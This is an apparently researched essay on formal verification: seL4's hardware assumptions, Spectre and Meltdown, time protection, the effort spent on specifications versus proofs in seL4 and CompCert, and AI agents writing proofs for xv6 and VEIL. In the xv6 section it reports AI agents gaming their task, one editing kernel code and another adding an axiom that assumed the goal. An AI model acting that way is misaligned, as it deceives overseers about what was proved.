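Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs assume that the system has no DMA devices or that they don't misbehave. Ordinary drivers can't break the kernel's security, but anyone who wants the guarantees to hold must also verify the drivers for DMA devices. The project also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions.

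The last assumption is that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow. The project adds, "We know this not to be the case." This assumption applies only to the proof of confidentiality, which is about whether one program can learn another's secrets.

### What the confidentiality proof still establishes

Suppose program A has a secret and program B wants to learn it. Write s ~ t if B can't tell the system states s and t apart. In simplified form, a confidentiality proof shows:

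> If s ~ t, and the system moves from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ~ t′.

If two runs differ at the start only in A's secret, which B can't see, this rule ensures that B never sees a difference later. But the guarantee depends on the definition of ~. If ~ compares only the memory and registers that B can read, states that differ only in cache contents count as indistinguishable. B may still be able to tell them apart by timing its reads, because cached data arrives faster.

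The proof remains valid despite the false assumption, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model. seL4 states that the proof covers all storage channels in the kernel but not timing channels. If the other assumptions hold, the kernel won't leave A's secret in memory that B can read, or let the secret affect a stored value that B can see, which rules out many ordinary attacks. The proofs of functional correctness and of integrity (that programs can't change data without permission) don't need the assumption about channels.

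### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown families of attacks, which showed how serious such gaps could be. Both exploit the way fast processors work ahead. A processor guesses whether a condition is true and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the cache still contains whatever those instructions loaded.

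A program might read item i of a list only after checking that i is less than the length of the list. A verifier could prove, in an ordinary instruction-set model, that the program never reads beyond the end. In one form of Spectre, an attacker first supplies many valid values of i, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. When the attacker then supplies a value that is too large, the processor mispredicts, reads a secret byte beyond the end of the list, and uses that byte to choose which part of a second list to load. The processor soon discards this work, but the loaded part stays in the cache, and the attacker can learn the byte by timing accesses to the second list to see which part was loaded.

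Meltdown let a program on an affected processor read kernel memory that the page tables forbade it to read. The processor briefly used the forbidden data before enforcing the prohibition, and the data left a trace in the cache.

Neither attack revealed an invalid step in a proof. In the instruction-set model, the program doesn't read past the end of the list, because the model contains no discarded instructions. Timing attacks on caches were already well known, but in 2018 people learned how much the parts of the hardware that the model omits could reveal. seL4 had excluded timing from its theorem, so the discovery did not contradict its claims. But someone who had relied on similar proofs to keep secrets on a shared computer had good reason to reconsider.

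The x86-TSO papers show why the omission had seemed reasonable. Sewell and colleagues wrote that, for the usual kind of memory, programmers could observe nothing of out-of-order execution or caches "except in so far as they affect performance". This was accurate for their purpose of determining what values a program can read, but those effects on performance can also reveal secrets.

A proof-only system given just the instruction-set model could not have discovered Spectre, however capable it was, because that model includes neither wrong guesses nor caches. With a model that included guessing, caches and a clock, it might well have found the attack before people did. Processor designers knew about all three mechanisms, and what they had missed was mostly a consequence of combining them.

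### Time protection and a new contract

The seL4 researchers are now trying to prove that the kernel prevents timing leaks. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes their method, which they call time protection. For example, suppose programs S and T share a cache. T's activity pushes some of S's data out of the cache. S can detect this by timing its own memory accesses, and so learn something about what T has been doing.

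The kernel prevents this in two ways. It divides the larger cache outside the processor core so that T can't displace S's data. The smaller caches and other hidden state inside the core are harder to divide, so the kernel resets them to fixed contents whenever it switches between programs. The reset can take longer if T has changed a lot of data, and the delay would give S another clue. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it lets S run.

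Communication makes this more difficult. Suppose S may send data to T through shared memory, but T must not send anything back. Even when T only reads the shared data, it can push other parts of that data out of the cache, and S can detect the delay. Sison reports that copying the data between separate areas is slow and that reserving part of the cache for shared memory wastes space. A third method, which loads other data to displace the shared data, still leaks, and verifying it would require a model of how the cache chooses what to discard. The researchers have therefore moved to a RISC-V processor whose cache lets the kernel reset one partition at a time.

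According to Sison, the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The contract must guarantee that the kernel can partition or reset all hardware state through which one program could affect another's timing. The proof then doesn't have to model how long each memory access takes or how the processor speculates. If the kernel can't partition or reset some of the state that affects timing, the guarantee is false and secrets may still leak.

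A contract like this can also be a requirement for the chip's designers. Rewriting W can't make wheels turn on a flooded runway, but a chip designer can add a way to reset a cache. Designing the chip to meet the contract reduces how much people have to discover about existing hardware, though they still have to check that the chip meets it.

Researchers have implemented time protection in seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. In 2023 they published a formal definition of it for operating-system kernels. As of July 2026, the proof for seL4's abstract specification and its extension to the C code were still in progress.

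### How far further proof could go

seL4's developers reply to worries about their list that, in theory, further proof could eliminate every assumption on it. They have some evidence for this. They once had to trust the compiler and linker, but on some architectures an automatic tool now verifies the output of both. They also proved an earlier version of the startup code correct down to a precise, executable specification, and other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. Combining all of this in one framework remains a significant scientific challenge, but they consider it clearly possible.

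Such work replaces an assumption about one layer with a proof that relies on a lower layer. The chip's design files sit below the instruction set and describe how signals move through the circuit at each clock tick. These files are formal, so a proof-only system could take them as input. Arm already checks parts of its designs against its specification. A much stronger prover could perhaps derive the whole instruction-set model from the design, along with models of the caches and speculative execution. It could then look for leaks by checking whether two runs that differ only in a secret can take a different number of clock ticks.

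The design files would contain a great deal of evidence about the processor, which seriously challenges the premise that a proof-only system lacks the necessary evidence. But they would not show which behaviour the manufacturer promises to keep. Reid found tests that had passed on every processor Arm tried, but only because of accidents of design. For example, a test might check that an unused part of a register is always zero, although a later processor may use that part. A model derived from a single chip would include such accidents, and a proof that relied on them could fail on the next chip.

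The files also describe only part of the computer. The memory chips and devices have their own designs, often from other companies, and manufacturers usually keep such files secret. Some failures don't appear in any logical design. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the rows next to it, because the cells are close enough to disturb each other electrically. Researchers learned this by experimenting on real chips.

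The design is itself a model of the manufactured chip. A manufacturing defect, too much heat or a deliberate alteration can make the two differ. seL4's developers accept that some physical assumptions will always remain. They give the example of a cosmic ray changing a value in memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply. A designer can add circuits that detect and correct such errors, and a prover can show that the circuits correct any single flipped bit. To know whether that is enough, someone has to measure how often several bits flip at once.

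## Specification effort and proof effort in seL4 and CompCert

If a proof-only system did all the proving, people would still have to write the specifications. The records of seL4 and CompCert give some idea of how much work that would leave. Proofs took most of the effort in both projects, but it is hard to say exactly how much. It isn't obvious what counts as specification, and the totals people quote for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years. (A person-year is the work one person does in a year.)

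### Three descriptions of one kernel

The seL4 verification connects three descriptions of the same kernel. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running program or part of one) runs next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires the scheduler to go through the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The C code adds pointers, arrays and flags packed into single bits.

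The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning. The kernel's designers wrote the prototype and ran real programs on it through a simulator, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The team then rewrote it by hand in C, because the Haskell version was too slow. Klein and colleagues give the size and cost of each part:

| Part | Original code | Lines in Isabelle | Effort |
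|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 | 24 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | none | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | none | 55,000 | 3 person-years |

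Invariants took about 80% of the effort on the first proof, or more than six person-years. A proof-only system could in principle find and prove these intermediate specifications by itself. The second proof took less effort because the Haskell prototype was already close to the C code.

### What the totals count

The lowest figure, 11 person-years, is the sum of the two proofs in the table. The team spent another 9 person-years on proof tools, libraries and formal definitions of programming languages, and 7 person-months on the two specifications (4 on the abstract one and 3 on setting up the translation from Haskell). The total is then about 20.5 person-years, usually rounded to 20. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) gives a total of 22.7 because it includes the 2.2 person-years spent designing and writing the kernel.

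Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives 25 person-years for the whole project and about 12 for verifying the kernel itself. The 12 probably covers the two proofs and the specifications, which total about 11.6. His 25 includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group Trustworthy Systems, describes the 25 as covering design, documentation, implementation and verification, so it measures roughly the same thing as the 22.7. On the project's mailing list, Toby (2015), a member of the research institute that verified seL4, called 25 the raw figure that people often quoted around 2012 and recommended the 2014 paper instead.

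Dollar costs are harder to compare. Klein gives about $700 per line of code for the 25 person-years, while the 2014 paper gives $362 for the 22.7 person-years. For 8,700 lines, these figures imply labour costs of about $240,000 and $140,000 per person-year, which account for most of the difference.

The totals exclude the later proofs. Proofs of integrity and confidentiality took 4.1 person-years, checking the compiled program took about 2, and two smaller projects took 2.4, bringing the total to about 31. The team counted most of this later work week by week, but it describes the figures for the original kernel as rough, conservative estimates, so those figures aren't accurate to the decimal place.

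### Why a definition of C is a specification

A proof about C code needs a formal semantics of C, a mathematical definition of what each piece of C code does. For seL4, this semantics was partly an empirical claim about how the compiler GCC translates C. The computer runs GCC's output, so if GCC treats an expression differently from the semantics, the theorem does not describe the program that actually runs.

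The C standard is written in English, and it leaves many choices to the compiler, including the size of an ordinary integer, the padding between the fields of a record, and the order in which a program evaluates the parts of most expressions. Klein and colleagues had to add assumptions about GCC and their ARM processor. In some cases they restricted the code instead. If an expression contained several function calls, they proved that the functions had no side effects, so the order couldn't matter. They also didn't trust GCC to handle bitfields (small values packed into one machine word) predictably, so they wrote a tool to generate that code along with proofs of it. Other kernel programmers shared this distrust, but a mathematician who had read only the standard would have had no reason for it.

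The team later compared the compiled program with the semantics. They found small mismatches but no real compiler errors, according to the 2014 paper. One mismatch concerned strict aliasing, a rule that lets a compiler assume that pointers to different types usually refer to different memory. None of the mismatches made the kernel behave incorrectly.

This comparison also moved the C semantics out of the trusted base. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the semantics no longer has to match the C standard. If GCC and the semantics had the same defect, the comparison would succeed, and the rest of the proof would account for the defect. The C semantics became an intermediate specification, and people now have to trust the model of the processor's instructions instead.

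The published tables do not list the effort for the C semantics separately, but include it in the 9 person-years for tools and libraries. Klein points out that other projects can reuse the semantics once people have validated it, so the effort per project should fall.

### CompCert

CompCert compiles C into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert's development at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. CompCert's main theorem is that if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly program behaves as the source program does. The theorem's meaning depends on a semantics of C and a semantics of the assembly language, and these two definitions make up most of the top-level specification.

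Xavier Leroy, who led the project, described the compiler in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). It had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly. Each intermediate language has its own semantics, and each pass has a proof that its output behaves like its input. Leroy divided the 42,000 lines as follows:

- 10%, or about 4,200 lines, defines the semantics of all the languages.
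- 14%, or about 5,900 lines, is the compiler itself.
- 76%, or about 31,900 lines, is proof.

For seL4, the C semantics describes what an existing compiler does, while for CompCert it is the requirement that a new compiler must meet. Writing CompCert's semantics still took knowledge of how people use C. If the sum of two signed integers is too large to store, the C standard leaves the result undefined, and some compilers use this to optimize. CompCert's semantics makes the sum wrap around to a negative number, as it does on ordinary processors, and a good deal of existing C code relies on this behavior.

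### How much a perfect prover could save

Suppose a project takes a total effort T, and specification takes a share s of it. If a machine did everything else for nothing, sT would remain, so the effort would fall by a factor of

> T / (sT) = 1/s.

Removing the proof work could save at most this much. The saving is smaller if people still do other work, such as designing the system. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can get when only part of it speeds up.

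The seL4 total of 22.7 person-years is about 272 person-months. Leroy didn't break down CompCert's 3 person-years, so the table below uses shares of lines instead. These match shares of effort only if a line of definition took as long to write as a line of proof.

| What counts as specification | Share of the total | Largest possible saving (1/s) |
|---|---|---|
| seL4: the abstract specification (4 months) | 1.5% | 68 times |
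| seL4: also the executable specification and Haskell prototype (31 months) | 11% | 8.8 times |
| seL4: also all tools, libraries and language definitions (139 months) | 51% | 2 times |
| CompCert: the semantics of all languages | 10% | 10 times |
| CompCert: also the compiler itself | 24% | 4.2 times |

The estimate for seL4 varies by a factor of more than 30, depending on what counts as specification. None of the three definitions quite fits the argument about proof-only AI, which concerns only top-level specifications. The narrowest omits the C semantics, which people had to trust when the team finished the proof in 2009. The middle one includes the executable specification, even though the proof checks it against the abstract specification. The broadest counts proof automation as specification, which is clearly wrong.

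For seL4, the best fit would be the abstract specification plus the C semantics. The bound is 17 if the C semantics took one of the 9 person-years, and about 7 if it took three. For CompCert, the best fit would leave out the intermediate languages. If C and assembly accounted for half of the lines of semantics, the bound would be 20 rather than 10.

These bounds also assume that a machine could design and write the kernel from the abstract specification. If people had still done that work and a machine had supplied only the proofs and proof tools, seL4 would have taken 2.7 person-years instead of 22.7, or about one-eighth of the effort. That would still have greatly changed the economics of verification, since the 2014 paper cites a standard cost model's estimate of 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of this size with no proof.

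The bound falls as proofs take less effort without AI. The team estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years with the tools it had already built. If the specifications took as long as before, the narrow bound would fall from 68 to 24 and the middle bound from 8.8 to about 3.

Specification took a much larger share of the work in one of the later seL4 projects. The team wrote another description of the kernel, covering only who holds which access rights, and proved that the abstract specification refines it. The description took 7.2 person-months and the proof took 17.2, so specification was 30% of the work and the bound is 3.4. These figures come from careful weekly counts, unlike those for the original kernel, and they suggest that 1.5% should not be treated as typical.

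### Specification size as a predictor

The seL4 records also show how the size of a specification relates to the size of its proof. Staples and colleagues published two studies of this relationship, and Matichuk and colleagues published a third in 2015. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, which shares several authors with these studies, summarizes all three.

Staples and colleagues compared the specification and code for each of the kernel's system calls, the requests that programs can make to it. Calls with longer specifications had longer code, in a roughly linear relationship. The correlation between the lengths of the abstract specification and the C code was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers also used the user manual to count function points, a standard way to estimate software size from what users can do with it. Function points barely predicted the length of the code, with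 a correlation of only 0.19. The formal specification evidently contained a lot of detail about the kernel that function points missed.

Their other study compared the length of proofs with the effort of writing them. Length accounted for 91% of the variation in effort across six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications, and 93% across 24 contributions by individual people. But the number of lines per week differed considerably between the two comparisons, so a manager couldn't simply apply the rate from one to the other.

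Matichuk and colleagues counted the distinct definitions each lemma's statement depends on and compared this count with the length of the lemma's proof. They studied four parts of seL4 and two unrelated Isabelle projects. In all six, proof length grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, this quadratic relationship accounted for 94% of the variation in proof length.

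In most cases, however, the fit was much weaker until the researchers excluded definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof. Nobody can identify these definitions exactly until the proof exists. The researchers argue that an experienced engineer could guess which ones are irrelevant, but relying on a guess makes the measure less useful for forecasting. The steepness of the curve also varied widely between projects. Blanchette and colleagues later applied the method to about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, and the curve fitted well for only about 50. Software verification entries were especially common among the best fits.

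Suppose the pattern held for whole systems. If writing a specification of size n takes effort an, and proving it takes cn², then

> 1/s = (an + cn²) / (an) = 1 + (c/a)n.

The largest possible saving would then grow with the size of the specification. A kernel with a specification twice as large as seL4's would have a narrow bound of about 135, compared with 68 for seL4. Proof-only AI would therefore help most with the largest systems.

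I would not put much weight on this extrapolation, if only because lemmas are not whole systems. Klein and colleagues warn that the three studies measured different things and that nobody has yet built a predictive model from them. Dividing a system into independent parts also reduces the proof effort. Two independent parts of size n take 2cn² in total, while one interdependent system of size 2n takes 4cn². Klein thinks microkernels are unusually interdependent, so many application programs should take less effort to prove, which makes the possible savings in effort smaller.

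### What lines and hours leave out

Line counts and hours measure the effort that goes into a specification, not how much depends on it. The abstract specification of seL4's scheduler is only a few lines long, and it always permits the scheduler to choose the idle thread. A kernel that ran only the idle thread would satisfy those lines and never run a user's program. The team left scheduling open on purpose so that the lower layers could choose a policy, but anyone who relies on the abstract specification alone has no guarantee that a particular program will ever run.

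The abstract specification also leaves out timing. The team first calculated that the kernel could take around one second to respond to an interrupt in the worst case, far too slow for many aircraft or medical systems. Redesigning the scheduler, one of several changes the team made, took 9 person-months of verification, more than twice the effort of writing the original abstract specification. A perfect prover would have saved that verification work, but somebody would still have had to know that the kernel's users needed a quick response.

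The seL4 team once added a faster way for programs to reply to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A perfect prover would make such changes much easier to try, which might be as valuable as the original saving in proof effort.

The hours recorded for proof also include some specification work. While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, and about half concerned bugs in the algorithms or design. Someone may have to decide which description is wrong, as with the contradiction in Arm's manual. If each of the roughly 250 bugs had needed one day of human judgment, that would add about a year of work. The narrow share would then rise from 4 months to 16 or 17, and the bound would fall from 68 to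 about 16.

The largest omission from the 4 person-months figure for seL4's specification is the years of learning that made it possible to write it so quickly. seL4 belongs to a family of kernels called L4, which researchers had been developing since the 1990s. Heiser and Elphinstone, two of seL4's developers, describe how L4 kernels went into billions of mobile devices. The people who wrote seL4's specification knew from this history which operations a small kernel needs and which designs are too slow. They also knew how ARM processors handle memory and interrupts.

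CompCert's 3 person-years also don't include the decades that programmers and compiler writers spent working out what C programs should do. We therefore can't infer from the 1.5% share how hard it would be to specify a system without this knowledge.

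## How much proof labour AI systems have taken over

The bounds for seL4 and CompCert assumed a machine that could do all the proving. AI systems can't do that yet, but they now do a large share of it. The evidence comes from benchmarks built from old seL4 proofs and from a few new projects in which AI agents wrote nearly all the proofs. The projects are more informative because benchmarks leave out much of what makes verification hard.

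### Re-proving seL4's theorems

Researchers make a benchmark from seL4 by deleting the human proof of a theorem, asking an AI system for a new one, and checking it with Isabelle. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 27.06% as the best earlier success rate, which the Selene project reached with GPT-4 on 340 theorems. The paper's own system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6%.

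These figures may not show steady progress, because each project chose its theorems differently. Selene sampled relatively easy ones, with human proofs of one to five lines. Zhang and colleagues took every theorem in ten files, one from each category of seL4 proof. The project by He and colleagues used three held-out sets from a collection of 29,125 theorems. When they ran Selene's prompting method with GPT-4o on those sets, it proved only 5.6% of the theorems, so the choice of theorems evidently matters a great deal.

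The systems also got different amounts of help. AutoReal was given the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, so it didn't have to search a huge library for them. On one file of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. It also had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and with only 5 attempts its overall success rate was 37.12%.

The system from He et al. had to find its own lemmas. It builds a proof one step at a time. Isabelle supplies the current proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for each. A small language model proposes 128 next steps, and Isabelle runs them. If a step fails, the system tries replacing the step's lemma with one with a similar name, or its tactic (a command for a standard kind of reasoning) with a more common one. It discards any new state that duplicates an earlier one or has a counterexample, ranks the rest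 by the model's confidence, and continues from the best. If the search fails, it passes the most promising states to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that sends goals to conventional automatic provers.

The system works much better on short proofs. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Across the test sets, the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof. If every line took equal effort, removing those lines would reduce the proof work by a factor of about 1.6, far less than a perfect prover could.

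He and colleagues also estimate that their system saves 79.8% of the human effort when a person writes the beginning of a proof and the system finishes it. But this measure counts a one-line proof as much as a fifty-line proof. It also gives full credit for every theorem the system proves unaided. Those theorems contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the human help adds only about two. The 36.2% figure is a better guide to how much writing the system would save.

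### Why a new verification is harder

A theorem in a finished library is almost certainly true, because someone has already proved it. In a new verification, nobody knows yet whether the statements to be proved are true. The seL4 team changed its specifications hundreds of times during the first refinement proof, so many of the statements it tried to prove must have been false. A prover can waste days on a false statement.

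The library also contains the lemmas that lead up to each theorem. People had already divided a very long argument into pieces that a person could prove, often in a few lines. AutoReal's 341 successful proofs total only 670 steps, or about two each. Most of the effort on seL4's first refinement proof went into invariants, including working out which ones to state, and the benchmark provides those invariants already written.

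seL4's developers had also written tactics for their own kind of proof. The most important is called wp, for "weakest precondition". It works backwards from what a piece of code should achieve to what must be true before the code runs. Both AI systems learned from thousands of seL4 proofs that use it. He and colleagues tried one theorem on two large general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both misused wp or cited lemmas that don't exist. The people who start a new project have no such tactics or examples to learn from.

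### The xv6 project

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the use of AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system that Kaashoek co-wrote. The agents were mostly Anthropic's Claude models running in a coding tool. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4's, but it is harder to verify in several ways. It runs on several processor cores at once, allows interrupts while kernel code is running, and has a file system that must survive power cuts. It was also not designed with verification in mind.

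The proof is about the compiled program, running on the official RISC-V model in Sail. It therefore does not rely on the compiler, the kernel's assembly code or its startup code being correct, whereas seL4's original proof had to assume that all three were.

The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. By the October 2026 revision, the proof had about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of them, and conventional tools generated the rest. The surviving records, which lack about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts from the two authors. These prompts total about 160,000 words, though half of them are 13 words or shorter. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rent for several large virtual machines.

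Two people working for 102 days would amount to less than seven person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 team did not record its hours and the two theorems cover different properties. The xv6 proof doesn't show that programs keep making progress, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. Still, differences like these are unlikely to account for most of such a large gap.

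The main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of several listed error messages, and nothing else. The theorem also covers a few other commands, combinations of them, and files that persist after the power goes off. It doesn't restrict what appears on the screen if the user does something destructive, such as overwriting the program that reads commands, but the kernel must still protect its own data.

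This theorem only limits what the system may print, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by running xv6 and checking that it prints something. That test is sensible, but it is not part of the proof.

Apart from the RISC-V model, the definitions behind the main theorem come to 4,627 lines. This is less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote, so humans don't need to read nearly all of their work. But it is about 70% of the length of the kernel itself, and anyone who wants to check the whole statement must also read or trust about 21,000 lines of RISC-V model. The full top-level specification is long, even with a short summary like the one about "hello world".

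### What the agents and the people did

The agents wrote the proofs and most of the intermediate specifications. They also repaired the proofs whenever the kernel changed. This would have been tedious for a person, because the proof is about the compiled program, and a small edit to the C code can change nearly every address in it. The kernel was updated 26 times, and across the 25 updates that could be measured, the median repair took 35 minutes and two prompts. An agent later translated the whole proof from Rocq to Lean with much less supervision than the original needed.

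The authors chose what the main theorem should promise, planned the proof, and had to supply many of the abstractions. The agents first wrote the file system's specifications directly about the bytes in disk blocks. These specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. The agents succeeded after the authors had them describe files, directories and the directory tree instead.

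Agents were also poor at planning proofs about code that runs on several cores. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner and only the owner may use it. Suppose several cores add 1 to a shared counter, and a lock keeps them from doing so at the same time. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that acquires the lock also acquires the counter, so the proof can treat the addition as if no other core were running. To release the lock, the core has to give the counter back. Deciding what each lock owns and when ownership moves is easy for one counter but harder in a kernel with dozens of locks, and it took manual effort from the authors. Once they had decided this for a function, the agents could usually complete the proof.

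When a goal was too vague, the agents could spend days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers say that in each case they had not fully understood the problem. They threw the work away, used what they had learned to state the goal more precisely, and started again. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts each.

Agents also sometimes changed the problem. One couldn't prove that a function that allocates space for a new file was correct, so it edited the kernel's code to make the proof work. On another attempt it added an axiom that assumed what it needed to prove, which was caught by an automatic report of the axioms behind the main theorem. The function had been unprovable because of a real bug elsewhere. When a program deleted a file, the kernel marked the file's slot as free slightly too early. Another program could reuse the slot in that interval,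 and the slot could then be lost until the next restart.

### Bugs in the kernel and the hardware model

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a text-search program that comes with xv6, one in the official RISC-V model, and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

Several of them show how a proof exposes conflicts between intermediate specifications. xv6 had two ways of sending text to the console, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each had its own specification and a correct proof. But both proofs required exclusive ownership of the same hardware queue, so they could not both be part of the whole-system proof. The two pieces of code could in fact run at the same time and overfill the queue. The fix was to make both use one lock.

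The bug in the RISC-V model concerned page tables. Each entry has bits that record whether a program has used or changed the page. In the model, a core that updated these bits wrote the whole entry back without checking that it was still valid. If one core deleted an entry to free memory, another could therefore accidentally restore it. The authors noticed the bug when they couldn't complete a proof about page tables. They proposed a correction, and the model's developers agreed that the problem was real.

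Another bug was in xv6's version of "kill", the Unix operation that ends the process with a given number. Unused slots in xv6's process table had the number 0, so a request to kill process 0 marked an empty slot, and the next process to use that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's safety invariants. Writing a specification for "kill" exposed the bug, because an accurate description of the code was so strange. A specification that allowed the strange behaviour would have been consistent and provable, so proof alone did not settle what to do about the bug.

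### Testing the machine model

The proof depends on the RISC-V model and on the authors' own models of memory, devices and power failures. To test these models, the authors had agents write 77 short assembly programs and ran the programs on a real RISC-V board, on a simulation of the CVA6 processor design, and on QEMU, which emulates a whole computer in software. They ran the disk and console tests only on QEMU, because the other two have different devices.

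Each test leaves its results in a small area of memory. Every observed result needed a proof that the model could produce it too. If several cores were racing, this meant finding an order of events in the model that led to the same result. A test also passed if the model left the operation undefined, because the main proof separately shows that xv6 never uses such operations.

They found 35 discrepancies. Their original memory model put all reads and writes in a single order, but QEMU, running on an x86 machine, produced results that no such order could explain. They replaced it with a model that allows delayed writes, much like x86-TSO, and also lets a core reorder its reads. Their disk model completed requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's disk sometimes didn't, so they changed the model and redid the proof of the disk driver. Unlike QEMU, the board went on executing old instructions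 after a program had overwritten them, until it received a special instruction to refresh its cache.

The finished model still sometimes requires a core to discard a stored page-table lookup that QEMU keeps, a known mismatch that was left unfixed. RISC-V's rules also let chips reorder memory operations more freely than the model does, so the theorem would not cover a chip that used this freedom.

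Running programs on something outside the proof revealed the mistakes about memory order and the disk, as it had for the x86 researchers years before. The proofs had not revealed them, and agents had proved a good deal about xv6 with the earlier models, which were consistent but too narrow.

### The vacuous crash-safety theorem

Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the parts were finished and to archive the notes. The agent replied that the proof that the file system survives crashes was unfinished. Rocq had already accepted a proof of a crash theorem, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk instead of the disk as the crash had left it, so it showed nothing about recovery.

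An agent had noted this much earlier in a long design document that the authors had not read in full. They then replaced the theorem with one in which the contents of the disk persist.

The original theorem was mathematically sound, but it was the wrong theorem for xv6 because people expect their files to be there after a power cut. It would be true of some real computers, such as a library terminal that restores its disk whenever it restarts. The agent evidently took into account what xv6 users expect, since it described the theorem as vacuous. A system with only mathematical knowledge could have proved the same theorem but would have had no basis for objecting to it.

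### VEIL

A second new project comes from Succinct, a company that builds zero-knowledge proof systems, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. Its VEIL method adds this privacy to existing systems, and nobody outside the company had yet reviewed the security argument, which is about 30 pages long. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes how the company used Claude to formalize the main theorems in Lean.

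The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas Dalal says formalizing a proof often takes experts ten times as long as writing it by hand. Most of the human time went into definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Claude wrote the proofs with little supervision. The work also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a stronger form of privacy than one protocol provides.

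These are a company's estimates about its own product. The company doesn't report hours, and nobody formalized the same paper without AI for comparison. But the account of what went wrong is specific and not very favorable to the model.

Claude couldn't find a good formal definition of an "interactive protocol", so people designed one. It also confused the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every door has a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every door". It defined attackers who remembered less than a real attacker would, so the theorem would have covered only weaker attacks. Lean could not detect any of these problems. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and using the model only for proofs.

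Some of these mistakes depend little on facts about the world. A system trained on formal cryptography could learn the usual order of the quantifiers, but what an attacker can remember depends on what happens when somebody runs the protocol.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Kleppmann predicted that once AI made proofs easy to produce, the difficulty would move to specification. VEIL fits this prediction well, and xv6 fits it only in part.

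According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the slowest part of developing the proof was changing existing specifications. To prove the theorem about "hello world", they had to strengthen the specifications of many system calls. Each failed attempt exposed one more weakness, and each round took about an hour. They shortened the process by having several agents review a design before anyone tried to prove it. Most of this work concerned intermediate specifications, which serve as lemmas, so Kleppmann's concern about whether people had chosen the right properties does not apply to them.

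Proof is also still the limit in places, including the long seL4 theorems and benchmarks that score specifications and proofs separately. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark by Ye, Yan and colleagues, models write code, a specification and a proof in Lean for small programming tasks. With one attempt at each, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of the tasks and a successful proof for fewer than one in twenty.

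Such scores date quickly, and the result of a single attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can do when it can run the proof checker and try again for hours. The tasks are also textbook exercises with clear English descriptions, which makes the specifications unusually easy to write. CLEVER, a similar benchmark from Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a hidden one. A model can therefore write a correct specification and still fail because it can't prove the equivalence.

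The evidence suggests that Kleppmann is right about projects where experts direct capable agents, but that his claim may be premature for everyone else. The xv6 researchers had spent years on verified file systems, so their results don't show that an ordinary programming team could have done the same in 102 days.

### What the provers had learned

None of these successes shows directly what a proof-only system could do, because nearly all the provers began as general language models:

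| Prover | What it learned from or uses |
|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4, a general language model |
| AutoReal | A general model for code and language, then seL4 proofs with explanations in English |
| He and colleagues | A general language model, then 181,887 pairs of seL4 proof states and next steps |
| xv6 and VEIL | Claude, a general language model |
| Sledgehammer | No language model: conventional provers and a filter that selects relevant lemmas |

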